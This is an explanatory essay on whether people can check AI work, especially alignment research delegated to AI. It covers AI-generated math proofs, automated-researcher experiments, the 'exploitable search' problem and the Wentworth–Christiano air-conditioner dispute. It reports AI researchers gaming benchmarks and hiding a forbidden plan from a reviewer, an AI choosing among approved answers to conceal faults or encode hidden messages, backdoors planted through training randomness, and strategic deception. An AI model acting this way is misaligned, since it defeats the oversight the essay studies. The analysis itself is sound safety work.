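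Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti reports OpenAI's explanation that it found them in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that outside experts found the error behind the three withdrawals. If outside experts did find it, that would suggest OpenAI's own checks had missed a mistake that others could find in a day.

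Lean would have rejected a proof that contained the sign error. But if an AI system had translated the manuscript into Lean, it might have corrected the sign without reporting the change, as happened with the false factorization. The manuscript would then still have been wrong, even though Lean had verified the theorem.

Seven weeks after the release, most evidence about the unformalized results still came from individual experts' judgment. Infobae quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

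Knowing how often the model failed would help people judge the proofs that seem correct. Suppose the model had offered a proof for each of 4,000 problems and 350 of the proofs were correct. A reviewer who accepted every correct proof and caught 99 percent of the wrong ones would still accept about 37 wrong ones, so roughly one accepted proof in ten would be wrong. If the model had instead reported failure on most of the problems it couldn't solve, the same reviewer would accept far fewer wrong proofs. The reliability of a Lean check doesn't depend on the ratio of wrong proofs to correct ones.

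Some of the manuscripts are hard to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its response described at least one of the prominent results as a serious hallucination. A reader can do little to confirm a verdict like this unless it specifies which step fails.

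Proofs were also hard to check in First Proof, a challenge that asked AI systems to prove ten research-level results. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the First Proof team, said that the first round had taught the organizers how difficult checking could be. Some of the errors were ones that no person who understood the terminology would make. Another mathematician, Daniel Litt, complained that a crucial mistake in a model's proof may be hidden deep in a tedious calculation. Experienced reviewers know where human authors tend to go wrong, but this knowledge is less useful if AI systems go wrong elsewhere.

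In a later case, OpenAI has given outsiders even less to check. On October 26, it announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the committee wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. At ten pages a day, one person would need about 115 working days to read it once.

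## Alignment research done by AI

Deciding whether an objective is safe for a superhuman system is part of alignment research. In 2022, OpenAI planned to have AI systems do much of that research while people checked the results. People would then have to judge an AI's method for judging objectives instead of working one out themselves. They would usually lack the kind of formal specification that makes a Lean proof checkable.

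### Leike's case for evaluation

In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike, then at OpenAI, argued for building an AI system good enough at alignment research to help people progress faster, and trustworthy enough for that one job, rather than looking for a final solution to alignment. People would discard any of its work they couldn't evaluate rigorously.

He gave several examples to support the claim that evaluation is easier. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they could never play at that level. Shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Employers judge their staff in far less time than the staff spend working, and if those judgments were worthless, companies that skipped them should be outcompeting the rest.

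His fifth example, academic review, is the closest to alignment research. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers might spend a total of 12 hours reviewing it. When the conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees agreed on 77 percent of decisions.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, draw a less favourable conclusion from the same trials, which suggest that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. This is compatible with the 77 percent agreement. Suppose two committees each accept 24 papers out of 100, and 12 of these are the same. They then agree on 76 papers, but if they had each picked 24 at random, they would still agree on about 64. So reviewers do better than chance, though by less than the 77 percent suggests.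 Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions are correct, since two committees can make the same mistake.

Leike granted that some tasks are easier to do than to check. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is really yours, and encrypting a picture of a dog is much easier than telling whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of one. He presented his five examples as strong evidence, though not proof, that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. If it weren't, he added, human researchers would be in trouble too, because somebody who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again.

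This is a good reply to anyone who trusts human research but would reject all AI research on principle. But it doesn't show that evaluation is easy, and Leike named two situations in which it might not be. One is deliberate deception. A malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and an evaluator who had never heard of this trick would find nothing wrong with the code. The other is code that seems too dangerous to run before it is reviewed. Rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

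*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research done by AI may be harder to check than research done by humans, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an AI doing research might name a test for hidden scheming "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. So even if people can check each other's research well enough, they may not be able to check an AI's.

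### Measurements, experiments and arguments

Alignment research includes many kinds of work, and some are much easier to evaluate than others. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is a philosopher who considers this difference central to whether AI can do the research safely. He divides research roughly into three kinds:

- Some work aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score, and evaluators only have to see whether it rose.
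- Ordinary science asks whether an experiment was well designed, whether a theory fits the data and whether its predictions come true.
- Conceptual research makes claims that nobody can yet test by experiment or formal proof, so evaluators can only think about whether they are right.

Carlsmith places much alignment research in the middle group, where it has advantages over other sciences. A neuroscientist can measure only a little of a living brain, but an AI researcher can read and change every part of a model and repeat an experiment quickly. He worries more about conceptual work, such as describing a danger that nobody can yet study or arguing that a whole safety plan is adequate. People have a poor record of settling questions by argument alone, as philosophy and political debate show. But conceptual work can become testable. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance that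 astronomers could check against the motion of Mercury.

He mainly hopes that AI systems will automate the experimental work first, and that experiments will then show how to evaluate conceptual work. Researchers could deliberately insert errors into philosophical arguments and see whether AI reviewers catch them. They could also have AI systems forecast the future of a simulated society, then run the simulation. The target is an AI about as good as the best human researchers, so evaluators would be judging something like a colleague's work.

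Evaluators can also consider how a result came about. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be less convincing. Similarly, evaluators might trust an AI's argument because they have studied how that AI behaves, but an AI that is deliberately misleading them could behave well whenever they study it. Carlsmith therefore thinks researchers need to rule out this kind of deception before they rely on such evidence. He also doubts that better procedures can make up for every lack of expertise. A crowd of average online workers probably couldn't evaluate a new result in string theory, however well organized their debates were.

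Judging an objective involves measurement, ordinary science and conceptual argument. If the objective is to make people smile, researchers can measure how many smiles a system produces and run experiments to find out whether stronger optimizers produce them in stranger ways. The conclusion that a system far stronger than any in the experiments won't find a terrible way to produce them is mostly a conceptual claim, because nobody can safely run that system to see. Carlsmith notes that rocket and nuclear engineers also vouch for cases they can't risk testing, by extending a rich understanding of the cases they have tested. That works well when the same known causes operate in the new case, but whether they do is in dispute for a much stronger optimizer.

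The judges must also combine many results into one decision. Bowkis and colleagues warn that this can go wrong even when each study was done correctly, because the studies may depend on the same assumption. Suppose ten studies all suggest that an objective is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 5 percent chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes them all misleading, the chance is at least 5 percent. If copies of one AI model did all ten studies, the studies would be especially likely to share unstated assumptions.

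### Judges in an essay contest

In an online discussion about handing alignment research over to AI, Yudkowsky questioned whether people can tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones. As an example, he supposed that whenever Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, holds an essay contest on what it is getting wrong, the judges give the prize to somebody who says that AI is even less dangerous than Open Philanthropy thinks. He asked how anyone could use such verdicts to train an AI with better views on alignment than the judges have.

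Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest was for essays published between September 2022 and May 2023, with first prizes of $50,000. The winning essays were generally more sceptical of AI risk than the organization was. An organizer wrote in the discussion of *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) that this wasn't surprising, because the judges had wanted the best challenges to their own view. The organizer also said that the essays hadn't changed the judges' views very much and that other employees might have chosen different winners. According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the judges looked for considerations that changed their beliefs, and they didn't endorse every conclusion in the essays they chose.

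So the contest is weak evidence that the judges prefer bad arguments, since they may have picked the best essays from the side they had asked to hear. But the objection doesn't depend on this contest. Yudkowsky presented his pattern as a supposition and asked what would correct the judges if they were biased. A judge who wrongly accepts a program can find out when it crashes, but one who gives a prize to a mistaken essay about superhuman AI may not find out until somebody builds the system. An AI trained on the prizes would learn to write what the judges reward, whether or not it was true.

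The reply in that discussion was that developers would do more than train an AI to repeat people's current opinions. They would build most of its ability on tasks with checkable answers, then train it further on tasks that are hard to check, trying to teach it how careful people improve their views. They could give it new evidence and see whether it changes its mind about as reasonably as the most reasonable people would. If it did, and if it wasn't faking its good behaviour, they could let it reason for much longer than any person could. It might then reach conclusions about as good as those people would reach given the same time.

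This doesn't require judges who already know the right answers, and it seems plausible for many subjects. But it assumes that an AI that reasons well where people can check will also reason well where they can't. Nobody has tested that assumption on the questions that matter here, and a test would require knowing their answers. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Good predictions show that the AI understands the existing tests, but if those tests don't measure honesty reliably, its experiments may not either.

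Researchers can gather indirect evidence, for instance by training an AI on easy physics problems and testing it on harder ones that experts can still grade. Success at each level would make success at the next more believable, but someone still has to judge whether alignment questions are the next level or a different kind of problem. Leike was optimistic but wanted to rely on generalization as little as possible. He compared relying on it to flying blind, because people who no longer evaluate a system's work can't tell when it stops being good.

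### Ten failures with benchmarks

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a researcher, with very different results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked it to find ways of training small language models to misbehave less. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that other people had already learned to measure, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards.

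For each failure, five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The AI researchers could build on each other's results.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. A method that raised good behavior from 60 to 70 percent of cases, for example, closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability, since a model can avoid harmful answers by becoming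 useless.

These rules made it harder to raise the score without improving the behaviour, but the best evidence of improvement came from tests the AI researchers hadn't optimized for. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the AI researchers never saw. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced misbehaviour for almost every failure and conversation length in simulated conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool. But when the AI researchers optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

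The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea for all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the AI, because people submitted each idea once and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The AI result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck.

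Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the AI researcher resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Others copied the format of a benchmark into the training data or hid a forbidden plan from the reviewer by disguising it. None of the detected cheats became a reported result. But the final reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that the AI researchers didn't recognize as cheating. Chen and colleagues note that their AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

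The results could be checked because people had already decided what counted as deception or a harmful answer and had written tests for it, so nobody had to judge whether a method was a good idea. A judge of objectives would have no such test for a failure that first appears in a much stronger system. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures among the limits of their approach. Their tests are also only stand-ins for how a model will behave in use.

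A smaller trial more closely resembled the problem of supervising a stronger system. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the model's score in Petri audits to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score itself, whereas the main experiment had used Petri as an independent test, so this result is weaker evidence that the model's behaviour improved.

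### Two questions without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues tested the same model on research that has no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it is used to. For each question, an AI agent had six days, $3,000 of computing credit for its own reasoning, and additional computing power for experiments to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors then reviewed the result.

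The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of computation, and their early ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too soon and settled for negative results. Both projects used less than half of their credit for reasoning.

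A person can reject research without repeating it. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, reviewed the work and objected mainly to this inference, calling it a "proof by example" fallacy. A careful reader can see the mistake without knowing which signal would have worked. Calling an objective safe because a few of its outcomes looked good is the same mistake.

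The agents' own AI reviewers had noticed this flaw and many others, and they never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, not by starting again. The reviewers' record is weaker evidence than it looks that AI can evaluate research better than it can produce it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Measuring the reviewers' accuracy would require showing them good papers too.

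The same limit applies to the human reviewers. They recognized two poor papers, which doesn't show that they would have caught a polished paper with a subtle error. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are too few to estimate how often AI research fails. The study's leaders also disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They did repeat one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw similar failures.

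The reviews were credible largely because the reviewers had already spent months on the same question and knew which approaches were promising and what a convincing answer would require. Kirgis and colleagues say that this kind of grading takes experts days, while the agent did the research in six days. Checking took little work only if the reviewers' months of preparation are left out. Nobody has a comparable answer of their own to which objectives are safe for a superhuman system, so judges of that research would start with much less knowledge.

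### Choosing among acceptable answers

Even if people could correctly evaluate every piece of research an AI produced, an untrusted system could still cause harm when many answers were acceptable, by choosing among them for its own ends. Hilton, Pfau and Irving (2025) call this the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search*. They focus on work where no single bad answer would be a disaster, but the effects of many choices add up over time.

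For example, an AI system might recommend one safety experiment a week from eight equally worthwhile options, any of which the judges would rightly approve. Each week, one of the eight would reveal a fault in the system. If the system chose at random, its chance of avoiding the revealing experiment for 20 weeks would be (7/8)²⁰, or about 7 percent. A system that chose experiments to hide the fault could avoid the revealing one every time.

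The judges would have made no mistake in any week, because each recommendation deserves approval. The harm lies in the pattern of recommendations. In the earlier calculation about searching past a fallible check, by contrast, a harmful answer got through because the checker wrongly approved it. If the judges knew which experiment would be revealing, they could notice that the system never chose it, but then they could run it themselves. The system could also use its choices to send a hidden message, much as debaters could with their small permitted errors. At three bits per choice, 20 choices carry 60 bits, enough for a 12-letter word at five bits per letter.

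Choosing which experiments to run is a large part of research. Leike thought that choosing them better could make alignment research much more effective, but this was also the part of the work he would least like to entrust to AI systems whose alignment was in doubt.

People could pick an answer at random if they had a complete list of the acceptable ones, but they usually don't, and a system asked to write the list could leave some out. They might instead try to limit the system's choice by accepting only answers whose text produces a certain hash, the scrambled string described earlier. As AISI notes, the system could get around a simple version of this rule by rewording the answer it preferred. If one text in 1,000 had the right hash, the system would need to try about 1,000 rewordings on average.

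Hilton and colleagues propose a game that rewards the system for being unpredictable in substance. In the example, an opponent secretly names one of the eight experiments, and the system then recommends one. The system loses if it picks the named experiment, because the opponent can point to an equally good alternative. A system that picks at random, with equal odds for all eight, loses one time in eight (12.5 percent) whatever the opponent does. A system that always avoids the revealing experiment has only seven left, so an opponent who has learned its habits can beat it at least one time in seven (14.3 percent). The best strategy is therefore to pick at random with equal odds, and the game works without anyone knowing which experiment the system would otherwise avoid.

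This reasoning assumes players with unlimited computing power, and the researchers weren't sure how well the game would work without it. The difference between 12.5 and 14.3 percent is also a weak incentive, and it would be even weaker with thousands of acceptable answers. Even perfect randomness helps only if enough of the acceptable answers are harmless. Hilton and colleagues' assumption about how many are harmless implies only that at least half of the system's answers would be good, and half is far too few if one bad answer can do irreversible harm.

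A commenter on the proposal preferred to keep the system's answers close to what a capable person would have written, since an answer chosen for a hidden purpose would probably look unusual by comparison. The reply was that this requires sufficiently capable people and would limit the system to roughly human ability.

The problem also arises when people ask an AI system to design its successor's objective. If many candidate objectives pass every test and differ only in untested situations, the system can submit one that serves its own purposes in those situations.

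## The air-conditioner dispute and the questions that divide researchers

Nobody can yet watch people check a superhuman system's work, so alignment researchers have looked for evidence in ordinary delegation, including shopping. Leike's example is a shopper choosing a phone, which he also used in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. In spring 2022, Wentworth offered the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon as a counterexample. He thought it had a serious flaw that most buyers never noticed. Christiano thought he was exaggerating, and Wentworth later ran a test in his own apartment.

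### One hose or two

A portable air conditioner stands inside a room and moves heat outdoors. A two-hose unit draws outdoor air in through one hose, heats it and sends it back out through the other, so no indoor air leaves. A one-hose unit splits room air into two streams, as Wentworth explained in *Preregistration* (2022). It pumps heat from one stream into the other, returns the cool stream to the room and blows the hot one out of the window. Warm outdoor air then leaks in through gaps in the building to replace the air blown out.

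Wentworth argued that buyers feel the cool air coming from the unit but don't blame the unit for warm air entering elsewhere. Manufacturers therefore have little reason to add a second hose, even though it would cost them little. Wentworth himself bought a one-hose unit in 2019 without knowing that such units existed, and was confused to find only one hose in the box.

Christiano agreed that one-hose units waste some of their cooling, and estimated the share with a simple formula:

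loss = (outdoor temperature − indoor temperature) / (exhaust temperature − indoor temperature)

The denominator is proportional to the heat that each unit of expelled air carries away, and the numerator to the heat that the replacement air brings in. If it is 90°F outside and 80°F inside, and the exhaust is at 130°F, the loss is 10/50, or 20 percent. Christiano suspected that his exhaust figure was too high, and put the loss at 25 to 30 percent. A second hose would then provide 33 to 43 percent more cooling, because 1/0.75 is 1.33 and 1/0.70 is 1.43.

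Wentworth expected a second hose to about double the cooling. He assumed that a one-hose unit draws about as much warm outdoor air into the room as it blows out cool air, so the room settles halfway between the two temperatures. Under this model, a unit blowing 60°F air on a 90°F day would cool the room to 75°F with one hose and 60°F with two. He acknowledged that this simple model depended heavily on its assumptions.

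Published tests didn't settle the dispute, because they measured something slightly different from what a buyer would want to know. Official efficiency ratings put one-hose units only about 15 percent below similar two-hose ones, but Wentworth found that 80 percent of a rating was based on conditions in which it was just 3°F warmer outdoors than in the room. For those conditions, Christiano's formula gives a loss of only 6 percent, assuming the same indoor and exhaust temperatures as before. Christiano agreed that the ratings favored one-hose units too much, though he thought by less than a factor of two. The review site Wirecutter had run one air conditioner in both modes and found little difference, but it had measured the temperature only within six feet of the unit.

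### The test and its readings

Wentworth made a second hose out of cardboard for his own air conditioner. He predicted, with about 90 percent confidence, that it would increase the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature by at least 50 percent. His median guess was that the difference would double.

He hung thermometers in each corner of a bedroom, in the middle of each wall and on the ceiling, and put others outside and in the openings for the two hoses. He then ran the unit with and without the cardboard hose, at two fan speeds, and took a final set of readings with the unit off. Wentworth's *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) gives the results:

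| Fan speed | Outdoor minus indoor, one hose | Outdoor minus indoor, two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |

Both men were wrong by the measure they had agreed on, and Wentworth was further off. But the room was 13.1°F cooler than the outdoors even with the air conditioner off. The room may have been slow to warm up, or cooler rooms next door may have kept it cool. Either way, much of the difference in the table did not come from the air conditioner.

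One way to correct for this is to subtract 13.1°F from the high-fan figures, which leaves 5.6°F of cooling with one hose and 9.1°F with two, an increase of about 62 percent. Wentworth instead compared the indoor temperatures directly. The room was at 68.9°F with the unit off, 66.3°F with one hose and 63.8°F with two, so the second hose nearly doubled the cooling, from 2.6°F to 5.1°F. One commenter pointed out that Wentworth had taken the unit-off measurement in the evening, when the outdoor temperature had fallen to 82°F. This made the cooling in both modes look smaller than it was and exaggerated the ratio between them. Wentworth accepted the criticism.

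So one afternoon's data can support an increase of 19, 62 or nearly 100 percent at the same fan speed. Another commenter, who had done a similar experiment with fairly expensive equipment, said that a building takes about a day to respond to a change in temperature and that each test should have lasted longer. Their own measurements were uncertain by about 1°C (1.8°F). The indoor temperatures with one and two hoses differed by only 2.5°F, so the experiment can't distinguish well between a modest benefit and a large one.

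The exhaust temperature was a clearer surprise, at only 98 to 100°F with one hose, far below Christiano's 130°F. Putting the measured temperatures into his formula gives a loss of about 57 percent, which means a second hose would provide about 2.3 times as much cooling. Wentworth took this as support for his guess.

Christiano still thought that 25 to 30 percent was about right for a typical case. He said he had made two mistakes that canceled out. He had overestimated the exhaust temperature and overlooked a point about leakage that another participant raised. Air already leaks in and out of an ordinary building, so a fan that blows air out increases the inflow by less than the amount it expels. Christiano thought this roughly halved the loss. He then raised his estimate to between 35 and 40 percent because the unit also has to remove moisture from the air that leaks in.

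A loss of that size means a second hose would provide 54 to 67 percent more cooling. This is above the 50 percent threshold in Wentworth's prediction, although his prediction was for one bedroom and Christiano's estimate was for a typical home in California. By the end, they disagreed less about the physics than their language suggested.

Christiano connected his mistake about leakage to his view that verification is easier than generation. He hadn't thought of the point himself, but once somebody raised it, he could appreciate it with very little knowledge of the subject. He expected to miss important considerations about AI similarly, even after hundreds of hours of thought. The leakage mistake is a fair example of a flaw that is easier to confirm than to find. But somebody who knew about buildings had to find it, and a person who consulted only Christiano and Wentworth would not have heard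 of it.

### Whether informed buyers would choose differently

Wentworth's main claim was about buyers rather than temperature. He claimed that they would pay for a second hose if they understood the problem. A hose costs about $20 on Amazon and the air conditioner $300 to $500, so he thought the hose would be worth buying unless the benefit fell well below 30 percent.

Several people disputed this. One had bought a one-hose unit despite knowing about two-hose units, because it was cheaper and had only one hose to connect each time it was moved. This buyer also noted that a two-hose design needs another fan, more internal ducting and a second window opening. Another commenter pointed out that Wentworth's one-hose unit had cooled his bedroom to about 66°F on a hot day, colder than many people want.

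A third commenter searched a large Dutch retailer and found that only 3 of the 694 models labelled by hose type had two hoses. They saw this as strong evidence that the market had adapted to buyers' needs, since people in the Netherlands use an air conditioner for only a few days a year. Someone with experience of US efficiency rules drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if a second hose adds 15 percent to the price and 25 percent to the cooling, even a buyer who doesn't care about electricity should get a smaller two-hose unit. Sales figures can't settle this, because buyers would make the same purchases whether they didn't want a second hose or just didn't know they wanted one.

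Reviewers have since described the trade-off. The *Black+Decker BPACT12HWT Air Conditioner Review*, from the testing site RTINGS, says the one-hose design hurts performance and efficiency but makes the unit more compact. The site's *Whynter Elite ARC-122DS Air Conditioner Review* says two hoses are more efficient "in theory". Buyers who read reviews can now learn about the flaw, so a better test of Wentworth's claim would be to explain it to a group of buyers and see how many change their minds.

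Wentworth thought the example still supported his general view, because he wouldn't have found such a product if they were rare. This is weak evidence, since he could pick from everything he had ever bought. If someone owns 500 products and one in 100 has a serious hidden flaw, they have about five examples to choose from. Before the test, Wentworth had said that the example was cherry-picked, so being right about it would prove little and being wrong would count against him. Afterwards he worried slightly that he was avoiding evidence against his view.

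Wentworth and Christiano never agreed on how much the dispute mattered for AI. Wentworth considered it a test of whether serious problems usually go unnoticed, which affects what people should do about AI. For example, he thought making AI companies liable for harm would help a lot if people noticed the harm, but otherwise he expected companies to end up with systems whose misbehaviour was too subtle for anyone to sue over. Christiano saw his objection as a correction to an overstated claim, with only slight relevance to alignment.

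### "Easy" and "easier than generation"

Two years later, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth tried to trace most of their disagreements to a single belief. His best guess was that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify. He thought this explained the rest of Christiano's outlook as he understood it: people can delegate alignment research to AI, large organizations mostly work, and AI progress will be fairly smooth because users notice bad software and developers have already fixed most of it. Wentworth thought that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find it worse than it needed to be in ways he would have paid to avoid. He thought the belief he attributed to Christiano was almost certainly wrong, but that AI might still succeed at most alignment work.

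Christiano did not reply in the discussion, but a commenter who seemed to know his views said the description wasn't accurate at all. According to the commenter, Christiano doesn't believe that verification is generally easy or that delegation always works, and he takes hiring seriously because it is hard to tell whether someone is good at a job.

Another commenter objected that Wentworth had replaced the original claim, that verification is easier than generation, with a different one. An undetected flaw in a refrigerator contradicts the original claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the flaw. The objection is correct, and it relies on the earlier distinction between the relative and absolute readings of the slogan. The relative reading is easier to defend but less useful to someone deciding whether to trust a system. The commenter conceded that their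 intuitions might come from a belief that verification is easy in absolute terms, but doubted that their views on AI depended much on that belief.

So the post didn't identify the one belief that separates the two men, but it and their earlier exchanges reveal several narrower questions on which researchers disagree.

### One property that nobody can check

Under the 2024 post, Wentworth denied claiming that most important properties are hard to check. He argued that one such property is enough, because if people will die unless a system has that property, and they can't tell whether it does, they can't safely leave its alignment to anyone else. He suggested three possible examples: whether the system is strategically deceiving people, whether it builds another AI, and whether its notions of "human" and "dead" extend to new situations as people's do.

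His everyday example was a chair and desk. A buyer can tell at once that a chair holds their weight. But if the screen is at a slightly awkward angle, they adjust their neck without noticing, and when it hurts hours later they may not know why.

This problem remains even when checking a system is easier than building it. Suppose a safe system needs 20 properties, and people judge each one correctly 95 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they judge all 20 correctly only 36 percent of the time, even if building the system is a thousand times harder than checking it.

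The commenter who had defended Christiano gave the best reply, which was that strategic deception takes different forms, and some are easy to detect. If researchers find those forms, they learn that their training process produces deceptive systems, and they can then stop using it or change it. If a process tends to produce five kinds of deception together, and people have an even chance of noticing each, they will notice at least one 97 percent of the time.

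This strategy works only if the obvious and subtle kinds occur together and if developers stop when they see a warning. The commenter thought the chance of finding every dangerous property was currently pretty low, so the strategy depends heavily on developers stopping. Another participant thought an AI company would more likely than not deploy many systems it knew to be deceptive.

Researchers could test the first condition by having one team train models in ways that might make them deceptive and another team audit them. If the models that deceive subtly nearly always deceive in cruder ways too, Wentworth would have reason to expect a warning before a disaster. Christiano's defenders would have to give up much of this argument if some models pass every audit for crude deception and still deceive people subtly.

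### Better checking by degrees

Wentworth and Christiano also debated AI alignment research in a 2022 thread about a minimal viable product for alignment, the kind of AI research helper that Leike wanted to build. The pessimistic side argued that until evaluation is nearly perfect, it has no advantage over generation. On this view, only a small fraction of the proposals that look good to a person are good, because being good imposes further requirements, and each one rules out a large share of the remaining proposals.

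If a good proposal has to meet 20 requirements and a random proposal has an even chance of meeting each, a reviewer who can check only 10 of them will approve about 1,000 bad proposals for every good one. A reviewer who can check 15 will approve 31 bad proposals for every good one, and a reviewer who can check 19 will still approve as many bad proposals as good ones.

The reply was that the argument applies just as well to human researchers. Their reviewers also miss things, so by the same reasoning nearly all of their persuasive work should be worthless, which few people believe. Most researchers try, at least to some extent, to meet the requirements that nobody checks, so their work isn't a random pick from everything that would get past a reviewer.

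This seems right, but it makes the answer depend on what the AI is trying to do. An imperfect reviewer can be quite useful if training has taught the AI to care about the requirements the reviewer doesn't check, but the pessimistic calculation is closer to the truth if the AI has learned only to win approval. The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, which used a weak judge, suggests that imperfect evaluation can help, but that the benefit may not last as training continues.

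A more direct experiment would train the same model against reviewers of varying ability and measure the real quality of its work with an answer key the model never sees. It would count against the pessimists if quality rose steadily as the reviewers improved, especially if this pattern held through long training. Christiano's side would have to reconsider if quality stayed low until the reviewers were almost perfect.

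### Whether AI helpers would report the flaws

The mistake about leakage suggests that people might evaluate work that is beyond them by having someone who knows more point out a problem, which they then confirm. Christiano expects AI systems to point out problems for human reviewers, as he argued in the exchange about software flaws.

Wentworth's explanation of product flaws gives this idea some unexpected support. One commenter had said that most people, unlike Wentworth, wouldn't spot the flaws in household products even if they researched them. Wentworth replied that the engineers who design a product often know it involves compromises a fully informed customer would reject, and he blamed bad organization and economic pressure. If he is right, the missing knowledge often already exists, and the buyer lacks only an informed source with a reason to share it, a role an honest AI helper could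 fill.

But he also expects serious problems that nobody recognizes, because nobody yet understands the relevant technical subject well enough. He thinks these problems are the main source of catastrophic risk from AI. A helper would have to discover the problem and explain it to people who lack the concepts, and they would have to trust that it wasn't withholding anything. Another commenter compared the situation to a customer with a vague idea for an app who relies on the programmer to tell them which questions to ask. How well that works depends on the programmer, and with AI it depends on whether researchers can get a model to report what it knows, as in the diamond-in-the-vault case.

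Researchers' own debates about alignment are also evidence. One commenter noted that these debates are the closest available thing to AI systems debating alignment, and that the researchers have found it hard to agree. The commenter expected Christiano to acknowledge this and answer that superhuman debaters would do better.

That answer could be tested on questions like the one about air conditioners, where two informed people disagree and a careful measurement could settle the matter. Researchers would give each person an AI helper, record both people's estimates before and after, and then take the measurement. If the estimates moved closer together and closer to the measured value, Wentworth would have reason to expect more from AI helpers. If both people became more confident but no more accurate, Christiano would have reason to expect less. The test wouldn't cover flaws that the helper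 fails to detect or has an incentive to hide.

### Learning from repeated tries

People can often make up for poor checking by trying again. In his 2022 response to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, the first time a system is powerful enough that a failure would be irreversible. But he expected them to learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then.

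The commenter who distinguished "easy" from "easier" described how this might work. Suppose people have systems twice as smart as they are and need to align ones that are four times as smart. If they aligned the first systems, those systems can help align the next, which should improve the chances of success. If they failed, more research by humans alone probably wouldn't have changed much. So delegating alignment work makes sense in either case, as long as progress comes in fairly small steps and people can't slow it down.

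Wentworth objects that a second try helps only if somebody notices what went wrong with the first. He thinks the market has had ample opportunity to fix one-hose air conditioners but hasn't, because buyers don't see the problem. Another participant listed products whose faults were discovered only after years of use, such as hydrogenated vegetable oil. The argument about successive systems is also weaker than it looks when people have failed without knowing it, because they would then be trusting deceptive systems to align even stronger ones and could miss a chance to stop.

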